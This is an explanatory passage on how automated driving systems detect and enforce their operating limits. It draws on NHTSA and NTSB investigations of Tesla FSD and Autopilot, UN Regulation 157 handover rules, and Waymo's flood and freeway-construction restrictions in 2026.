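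Suppose a person needs ten seconds' notice to take over a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The vehicle covers 300 metres in that time, so the monitor has to detect the limit at least 300 metres ahead. Time spent confirming the alarm adds to this distance. A camera monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 5% of them would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so designers usually wait for several alarms in a row. If the wait is two seconds, the monitor has to detect the limit 360 metres ahead.

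The end of a motorway is an easy limit to detect, because a map shows it from any distance. Low sun is also fairly predictable, since software can calculate the sun's position and compare it with the direction of the road ahead. Fog and dust are harder to predict. If a truck's limit is 200 metres of visibility, a monitor that triggers only when visibility falls to 200 metres gives no advance notice, and at 30 metres per second the truck would cover that distance in less than seven seconds.

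The alternative is to warn earlier. If visibility falls steadily from 1,000 to 200 metres over 600 metres of road, the truck covers that stretch in 20 seconds, and visibility drops by 40 metres every second. To give ten seconds' notice before visibility reaches 200 metres, the monitor has to raise the alarm when visibility is still 600 metres. At half the speed, it could wait until visibility is 400 metres. But mist often reduces visibility to 600 metres and then clears, so many of these early alarms would be unnecessary, adding to the false alarms that designers are already under pressure to reduce.

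### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns late and missing warnings. FSD, which Tesla now sells as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. It watches the road with cameras alone. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Tesla began moving away from a combination of cameras and radar in mid-2021. As part of that change, it introduced a degradation detection system, which should recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the terms used above, this is a check on sensor health, with a person as the fallback.

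On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (PE24031), covering about 2.4 million vehicles. It began with four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

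When NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. It learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the media, and two from Tesla. In the crashes it reviewed, the detector failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A consistency check on the model's output might have caught a vehicle that disappeared, but not one that FSD had never detected.

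Tesla itself found that the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. At the time, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting of crashes for parts of the period. Without a reliable way to find such crashes in its records, a company cannot tell how often its monitor misses the conditions that cause them.

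We can't calculate a miss rate from the nine crashes either. NHTSA selected them because they were crashes, so they leave out every time the detector gave a timely warning and the driver took over. They are still strong evidence that the detector can fail in ordinary glare and dust.

NHTSA closed the evaluation to upgrade it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a deeper stage of investigation that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In its opening summary, NHTSA extends its concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adds six recent incidents for analysis.

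### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. Several correspond closely to what anyone would need to validate a monitor. Tesla has to describe which reduced-visibility conditions the system can recognise and which it cannot. For conditions in which the system hands control to the driver, NHTSA wants four time intervals:

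- from the obstruction first coming into view to the system recognising it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to any alert
- from the alert to disengagement

At highway speed, a car travels about 30 metres in each second of these intervals. NHTSA also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For two versions of the detector, it asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or dust. It also requests monthly mileage since July 2024, which would help convert crash counts into rates.

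The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear". Ordinary rain and darkness may not qualify, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The boundary therefore depends on the vehicle's own equipment, as it does with a limit on the trucks' detection distance.

Two of NHTSA's requests concern the pressure to reduce alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. These changes would make the alert easier to miss, which would leave a driver in much the same position as if there had been no alert. NHTSA asks why Tesla made them and what studies it did of the effect on drivers. It also asks about every change since April 2023 intended to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in reduced visibility, including any loss of correct detections. The questions do not establish that Tesla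 made the detector less sensitive.

### Tesla's position and the state of the investigation

Tesla has made little of its case public, so the public account of the crashes comes almost entirely from NHTSA. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, arguing that disclosure would help competitors improve their technology and could help hostile people smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later answer that has no public version. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

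Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech* reports this in connection with a separate inquiry into traffic violations. On this argument, the driver is the main safeguard and the degradation alert is an extra one.

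The argument has some force, since a driver who is watching the road can see fog and slow down. But glare on a camera may hide a car that is plainly visible through the windscreen, and without the alert the driver has no reason to suspect that FSD no longer detects it. NHTSA suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was their responsibility to intervene.

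The safeguards can also fail together. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that drivers are paying attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses when the sun is low, which is also when it can blind the cameras facing the road.

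Tesla's public statements make it harder for drivers to know where the limit is. NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla posted on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed this would have little reason to take over when dust hid the road.

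Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the details of each crash, the driver alerts and the changes intended to reduce false detections. The answers on response times and the yellow alert were still due on 12 August. Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way in an article written after a crash on 13 October.

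## Stopping operation outside the limits

Detecting heavy rain makes a driverless truck safer only if the truck then slows down, stops or hands control to someone who can handle the conditions. Developers can enforce a limit in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they rely on the user. The table begins with the one that relies on the user most.

| Means | Evidence that it works | How it fails |
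|---|---|---|
| Text in a manual | Records showing that owners rarely use the system outside the limit | Owners don't read it, forget it or disagree with it |
| Warning | The share of limit exits after which users promptly take over | It comes too late, or users have learned to ignore it |
| Attention monitoring | Video showing that drivers who pass the check are watching the road | It checks hands instead of eyes, or waits too long |
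| Refusal to start | Attempts to start at many places outside the limit, all refused | The map is wrong, or conditions change after the start |
| Forced handover | Response times of ordinary people who were doing something else | The person is asleep, or takes over without understanding the situation |
| Automatic safe stop | The share of stops that succeed, and what happens after them | The system misses the exit, or stops somewhere dangerous |

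The last three are lockouts, technical controls that prevent operation outside the limits. A refusal to start acts only once, so a driver who switches the system on legally and then leaves the motorway still has to notice that the system is outside its limits. A forced handover covers departures from the limits during the trip but needs a capable person to take over, so only the automatic stop works with nobody at the wheel.

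Lockouts are also easier to test. If engineers try to start a system at 300 varied places outside its limit and it never starts, the 3/n rule supports the conclusion that the lockout fails at fewer than 1% of similar places. Engineers cannot test a manual this way because its effect depends on what owners do, which the developer has to measure in service.

### What Tesla stated and what it enforced

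Tesla's Autopilot shows what can happen when a company states an operating limit but relies on the driver to observe it. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Much of the evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), before drivers could use Autosteer, they had to accept an on-screen notice that it was designed for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. The Model X manual also contained more than 50 warnings about the limitations of Autopilot features. Yet drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever the car detected lane markings.

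Tesla did enforce some other limits. Autopilot would not start below 18 mph unless there was a vehicle ahead. It allowed up to 90 mph on divided roads, but on roads without a centre divider it limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit it had read from signs. Since the software already distinguished between the two kinds of road, Tesla could have prevented Autopilot from starting on undivided ones.

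The car could also stop itself. If it detected no hands on the wheel for long enough, it flashed a warning, then sounded an alarm 15 seconds later and another 10 seconds after that. If the driver ignored those for 5 more seconds, it switched on its hazard lights and stopped in its lane. This is the strongest measure in the table, but Tesla made it depend on whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, not on whether the road was suitable. A driver who touched the wheel often enough could keep using the system on an unsuitable road indefinitely.

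### Three fatal crashes

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot hit a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calculates that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic, and the car did not slow down. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver stay inattentive for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

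A similar crash killed a Model 3 driver in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A lorry pulled out of a farm's driveway and the car hit it at 69 mph. The road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the road as clearly outside Autopilot's operational design domain (ODD).

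The timing of this crash shows why attention monitoring could not replace a limit on which roads Autosteer could be used on. The driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no force on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the first warning came after about 25 seconds, so even a driver who never touched the wheel would have hit the lorry before the warning appeared. Even a warning at the 15-second maximum set by European rules would have been too late. A lockout based on road type would have blocked Autosteer when the driver tried to switch it on, so the driver would have had to steer, though the crash might still have happened.

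On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X on a busy motorway in Mountain View, California, into the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who was probably distracted by a phone game. An earlier crash had flattened the cushion in front of the barrier, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired the cushion.

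A lockout that allowed Autopilot only on motorways would have permitted this trip. Tesla's notice warned against roads where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous", and the markings near the exit had faded. But the notice gave no way to measure fading, so competent reviewers could disagree about whether the car was within its limits.

Better attention monitoring might have helped more. In those conditions, Autopilot allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel before its first warning, then gave another 30 seconds of warnings before the car began to stop itself. At 71 mph, a car could travel more than 6 km in that time. Autopilot steered towards the barrier less than six seconds before the impact.

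### Recommendations that remain open

After the Williston crash, NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions for which they had designed them (recommendation H-17-41). It also asked the carmakers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention (H-17-42), and asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying the restrictions (H-17-38).

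The other five companies told NTSB what they were doing, but Tesla did not formally respond. NHTSA answered that it had no current plans to develop such a method and would use its powers if it found a pattern of defects. NTSB listed both Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot's use and NHTSA's failure to develop the method among the contributing causes of the Delray Beach crash.

In 2020, NTSB classified Tesla's position on both recommendations as an unacceptable response. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk in October 2021 that she was "deeply concerned" by Tesla's inaction, according to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over 'Inaction' on Safety Upgrades* (2021). In August 2026, NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* listed a companion recommendation, H-17-43, as closed in 2024 but showed no closure for any of the three, which still appear to be open nine years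 after the board issued them.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA meanwhile investigated Autopilot itself, at first because Teslas were hitting stopped emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and closed the investigation, EA22002, on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts them as follows:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
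| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver unintentionally switched off Autosteer | 111 |
| Excluded: too little data, another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not in use, or unrelated | 489 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examines how long an attentive driver would have had to react. Investigators could measure this in 109 cases. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, enough time for a car at 70 mph to travel about 150 metres. In 19 of those 59, it was visible for at least ten seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

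The drivers had satisfied Tesla's monitoring and still weren't watching the road well enough, which is strong evidence that the monitoring did not ensure they paid attention. The evidence does not show how often Autopilot users look away, because the sample leaves out drivers who saw the hazard and braked in time.

The same figures are much weaker evidence about road limits. NHTSA did not break down the 211 crashes by road type, so they don't show how many happened on roads for which Tesla had not designed Autopilot. Some clearly did, such as the fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y hit a lorry turning across a rural highway with cross-traffic. But a car that hits a parked fire engine on a motorway may be within every road limit. The 145 crashes involving loss of grip are better evidence of a missing control, since NHTSA describes use in such conditions as outside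 Tesla's recommendations, although they concern the state of the road surface rather than the type of road.

Even a count of crashes by road type would not give a crash rate without the mileage driven on each type, just as the count of the trucks' incidents at roadworks needed the hours they spent there. When NTSB asked Tesla for studies of how drivers used Autopilot, its lawyers replied that it had no "data analysis on user habits". Tesla also did not learn of every crash. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, but only 18% of crashes reported to police involve airbags. The share of Autopilot use outside the limits was therefore unknown, and so was the crash rate there.

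NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with permissive operation. Tesla could have corrected that mismatch by checking drivers more strictly, restricting where Autopilot worked, or both.

### Recall 23V-838 and the doubts about it

Tesla chose stricter checks. On 12 December 2023 it filed recall 23V-838, a software update for about 2 million cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

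- Drivers can choose to start Autopilot with a single pull. With this setting, a driver who overrides the steering also switches off cruise control, and the car slows noticeably.
- Away from highways, the car checks attention more strictly as it approaches traffic controls.
- The car monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week.
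- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the alerts are larger and higher on the screen.

The second change responds to drivers using Autopilot off the highway. In the recall document, which Teslarati quotes, Tesla promises additional checks while drivers use Autosteer "outside controlled access highways", but none of the five changes prevents them from switching it on where there is cross-traffic. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings in its defect notice.

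By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The count doesn't measure whether the update worked. NHTSA already doubted the remedy when it closed the main investigation, and it opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists use "in environments the system is not designed for" among the matters to evaluate.

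There were several reasons to doubt the update. Twenty cars with the update had already crashed, nine of them in frontal collisions, six after losing grip and five after a driver unintentionally overrode the steering. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. Owners of existing cars also had to turn on the single-pull setting themselves, and could turn it off even while driving.

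Twenty crashes cannot show whether the recall lowered the crash rate. Weekly mileage with and without the update, which NHTSA requested from Tesla, would help answer that. The query appears to still be open, as NHTSA had published no evident closing document by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

### Whether the driver should decide

To explain why it did not restrict Autopilot by road, Tesla told NTSB that under J3016, the SAE standard, such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla considered Autopilot safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

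J3016 gives Level 2 features an operational design domain (ODD), and Tesla had published Autopilot's in its manual. Tesla also told drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets, which is hard to explain if the driver alone decides where it is suitable. That view is still partly right. J3016 does not describe Level 2 features as enforcing their own limits, and a driver can see things that no map contains, such as a tractor waiting at a gate. NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation, which ended in January 2017, also identified no defect.

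The weakest part of the argument is its condition that the driver stays attentive. Research cited by NTSB shows that people are poor at supervising automation and that long periods of reliable operation make them complacent. Some drivers will therefore look away, and some will misjudge where the system works. NHTSA had already said in its own enforcement guidance that manufacturers should allow for foreseeable misuse. The board concluded that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail" by relying entirely on attentive, knowledgeable drivers.

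The type of road matters even when drivers are monitored, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that drivers look away 5% of the time, and that Autopilot meets a hazard it can't handle once every 10,000 miles on motorways but once every 1,000 miles on roads with side turnings. If inattention and hazards are independent, there will be 5 hazards per million miles that nobody handles on motorways, and 50 on the other roads. Monitoring that halved inattention would reduce the 50 to 25, which is still five times the original motorway figure. Restricting the roads reduces how often Autopilot meets such hazards, and monitoring reduces how often drivers miss them, so neither replaces the other.

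Tesla could still argue that a lockout would do harm, because drivers who can't use Autopilot on an undivided road would drive there manually and might crash more often. To test this claim about crash rates, Tesla would need mileage by road type and a fair comparison with manual driving. Until it has that evidence, its own limit is the better guide to where Autopilot is safe.

Driver supervision can also be combined with restrictions on use. A UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, keeps the driver responsible at all times while stating that defined system boundaries limit when the assistance is available.

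### Handing over under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 makes the car responsible for stopping operation outside the limits. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives "instead of the driver on motorway-type roads", as the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains. The first version allowed up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised this to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

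Because the driver need not watch the road, the system has to recognise when it is reaching its limits and then hand over in stages:

1. The car issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take control. It also shuts off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else, as the regulation's text on MarkLines, a trade site, explains.
2. The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver, and makes the warning more insistent if there is no response.
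3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

The driver can take over at any point. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 while braking at that rate, so it covers more than half a kilometre before stopping if the driver doesn't respond to the request. If the car suddenly meets thick fog, it may have to drive for ten seconds in conditions beyond its limits. Its developer therefore needs evidence that the car drives safely just outside the ODD as well as inside it.

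The driver gets at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop, but may not understand the situation by then. Someone who grabs the wheel after three seconds ends the system's control, even if they have not yet noticed the lorry beside them. In comments to NHTSA on driverless systems, the NTSB (2021) asked for alerts that capture a person's attention and leave enough time to respond. Developers should therefore measure how well people drive in the first half-minute after taking over, as well as how quickly they touch the wheel.

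Both Autopilot and a system covered by Regulation 157 could stop a car in its lane when the driver failed to respond, but only the Regulation 157 system starts that sequence simply because the car has left the permitted conditions.

### The UN rules adopted in 2026

The global rules for driverless systems that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 cover more than lane keeping. They come in two versions for different groups of countries. Countries that apply UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) accept vehicles approved by one another. Global Technical Regulation 26, which countries including the US, Canada and China supported, does not require mutual acceptance. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expects Canada to update its own vehicle standards in the coming years.

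UN officials expect the new framework to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers will have to monitor performance continuously and record safety data, which should help reveal limits that fail in service. But the framework does not cover assisted driving, so it does not settle the dispute over Autopilot.

### When stopping is more dangerous than continuing

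The most obvious drawback of strict enforcement is lost availability. If the driverless trucks stopped at every alarm from the rain monitor described earlier, they would lose about 6% of their operating time, although they would be outside their limits for only 1% of it. Waiting for the weather to improve would increase the lost time. Owners who lose a feature on roads where it has always seemed to work may also press the manufacturer to loosen the limit.

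An abrupt or unclear handover can cause a crash. In the detailed part of its Autopilot analysis, NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which drivers had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident, by turning the wheel, while cruise control kept the car moving. Forty-three of these crashes happened less than five seconds later. A lockout that switched off automated steering at the edge of a motorway, with only a small message on the screen, could likewise leave drivers unaware that they had to steer.

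Stopping carries a risk that depends on where the vehicle stops. At the invented rate of 100 harmful events per million hours outside the limits, an hour of driving there carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. The table compares this with invented risks for a single stop:

| Place | Risk of harm per stop | Driving outside the limits with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | 1 in 10,000 | 1 hour |
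| Hard shoulder | 1 in 100,000 | 6 minutes |
| Rest area | 1 in 1,000,000 | 36 seconds |

If a truck meets a shower that will last ten minutes, stopping in a motorway lane is six times as risky as driving on. Stopping on the hard shoulder is somewhat safer than driving on, and stopping at a rest area is much safer if the truck can reach one quickly. But if only one alarm in six is real, stopping on the hard shoulder at every alarm is worthwhile only if real exits from the operating limits would last longer than about 36 minutes on average.

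These figures are based on the assumption that all driving outside the limits is equally dangerous. In fog so thick that the cameras detect nothing, even a motorway lane may be the best place left to stop. In most other cases, a truck should slow down and continue to the nearest safe place, provided its developer has tested it in those conditions. Better still, the truck can act on a forecast and leave the road before it reaches the limit.

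Choosing well requires records of how stops turn out, and the new UN rules may not produce all of them. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a fallback stop in an unsafe location or a conflict with other traffic during the manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records this comment and adds that the draft did not define an unsafe location. Negotiators changed the requirements on fallback and data recording before the June vote, so the final text may differ. If the gap remains, a manufacturer could count a truck's stop in the fast lane as successful.

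## Changing a limit after it has failed in service

After a failure in service, an operator usually has to change the operating limits before anyone fully understands what went wrong. A careful operator would take four steps:

1. Decide what was at fault. It could be the stated limit, the monitor that should have noticed the condition, or the system's behaviour after noticing it.
2. Impose a temporary limit that keeps the system away from the danger.
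3. Show that the system can detect and obey the temporary limit.
4. Write down, before collecting any results, what evidence would justify relaxing it.

The temporary limit often has to be set before the diagnosis is complete. In that case, it should be broad enough to cover every plausible cause. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had to impose such limits twice in 2026, first for flooded roads and then for roadworks on freeways (motorways). In both cases, more incidents followed Waymo's first fix.

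### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026).

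A car can end up in a flood for three different reasons, and each needs a different repair:

| What was at fault | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | The limits allowed flooded roads, and the car drove in as designed | Exclude flooded roads |
| The monitor | The limits excluded flooded roads, but the car didn't notice the water | Use better sensors or a better proxy |
| The behaviour | The car noticed the water and drove in anyway | Make it stop or turn round |

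In San Antonio, the car's behaviour was at fault. The defect, according to the filing, was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting potentially impassable water. Because such water may turn out to be passable, the repair also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Waymo could treat water of unknown depth as too deep, just as the trucks' rain rule treated a missing reading as outside the limits. The cars would then stop for some harmless puddles, and stopping on a fast road is also risky, so Waymo would need testing to find the right threshold.

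Waymo imposed a temporary limit the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It could do this within hours because it owns all the cars. On 24 April, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The permanent remedy was still under development on 11 May, when NHTSA, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), asked for an amended report describing it.

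Keeping the cars away from floods was sensible while Waymo worked on the cars' behaviour. But the temporary limit required Waymo to predict which roads would flood and when, which is harder than detecting water directly ahead, as the San Antonio car had to do.

### The Atlanta storm

A month later, on 20 May, heavy rain and storm drains clogged with debris flooded streets across Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car got stuck in the water before anything activated the temporary limit. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the company said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of Waymo's own triggers took effect.

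Rachael Knudsen, a video journalist at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in another Waymo that afternoon. Her car got stuck three times, and a 20-minute trip took two and a half hours:

- It tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out.
- It drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got out by itself.
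- Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars were getting through more easily on the left.

In the first of these incidents, the fallback put the car in the danger it was meant to avoid. The second incident suggests a different fault from the one in San Antonio. If Knudsen's account is right, the car didn't slow down for the water, so it may not have detected it. A repair that only made cars stop after detecting deep water would not have helped there. One incident may reveal only one of several faults, which is another reason to make a temporary limit wide.

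### Why a weather alert is a poor proxy for a flooded road

A car needs a measurement of the water depth in its lane. A flood alert covers a large area, and the depth in one lane can differ greatly from what the alert suggests because it depends on the shape of the road and the state of its drains.

Suppose rain from 10,000 square metres of street runs down to an underpass with a floor of 500 square metres. If 10 mm of rain falls and the drains are blocked, 100 cubic metres of water collects on the floor, to a depth of 20 cm. If the drains work, the underpass may stay nearly dry. At 60 mm an hour, 10 mm falls in ten minutes, and no measurement of the rain could show whether the underpass had flooded.

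An alert can also come at the wrong time. In Atlanta it came too late, and FOX 5 Atlanta reports that standing water and clogged drains still affected streets in Midtown after conditions had first improved. An operator who resumed service when an alert expired could send cars into the remaining water. Some floods, such as those from a burst water main, are not caused by weather. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a burst main.

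Waymo says it monitors forecasts and live weather as well as official alerts. Forecasts and live weather can give earlier notice than alerts, but they do not reveal a blocked drain. Waymo could validate its triggers against police records of flooded roads by counting how many floods the triggers preceded and by how many minutes.

Information about the roads themselves would be a better basis for the limit. A water-level gauge in an underpass measures the hazard almost directly. The first car to detect deep water can also close that street to the rest of the fleet. A permanent ban on underpasses known to flood would need no forecast, but it would not cover a street that had never flooded before.

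### Pausing whole cities

After the Atlanta storm, Waymo applied a much wider limit. By 22 May it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, according to SFist (2026). AccuWeather later listed six cities, adding Austin and Nashville, and reported that service had already resumed in some of them. Forecasts of more heavy rain contributed to these pauses, so Waymo no longer waited for a flood or an alert before pausing service.

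A dispatcher can pause new trips across a whole city without knowing which streets will flood or relying on a car's estimate of water depth. The pause must begin early enough for cars already on the road to reach somewhere dry, which a storm like Atlanta's may not allow. It also stops every trip on streets that stay passable, which will be the great majority in most storms.

Waymo was still using this method in November, seven months after the San Antonio car entered the water. It suspended driverless service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November because of heavy rain and localised flooding, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports.

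### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeways to public riders in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that one of its engineering directors said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and that collisions at higher speeds are more severe. Even so, Waymo placed no limits on which Los Angeles freeway routes its cars could take, as it told FOX 11 for *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*.

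Information about the main events of 2026 comes from Waymo's second recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and, for November, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless vehicles. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives the dates of the two November incidents.

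| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
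| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |

News reports date the return to freeways later than the filing does. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) gives July, and *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives late July. Waymo may have brought the service back gradually.

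Waymo diagnosed a detection fault and a behaviour fault in the May incidents. Some cars may not have recognised the construction zone, and others may have given too much weight to avoiding different freeway hazards. The June software update addressed both faults by improving recognition, giving construction zones more priority and making a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

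The November incidents show that these repairs were not enough, but they don't show which part failed. The three cars on Route 101 may have missed the closure or recognised it and responded badly. The car on Interstate 280 had a different problem, since it encountered a police vehicle slowing traffic, which a limit written only for roadworks would not have covered.

After the June recall, Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had made the same mistake with floods, construction zones and stopped school buses. Each time, it kept operating after a quick fix and then had more incidents. Koopman concluded that temporary operating restrictions are hard to make work because the operator has to track real-world hazards in real time.

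Three failures can't show how often quick fixes fail, because fixes that work attract no attention. But Koopman's explanation fits the evidence from Atlanta, where the restriction depended on information that arrived too late. The November incidents, which happened after Koopman wrote, also show that a longer pause and a full recall do not guarantee a working repair.

### California's power to restrict part of a service

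Before April 2026, the DMV could not have ordered Waymo off the freeways and left the rest of its permit in place. Under the 2018 rules, the agency's only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In August 2023, cars run by Waymo's rival Cruise blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the service down, so it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

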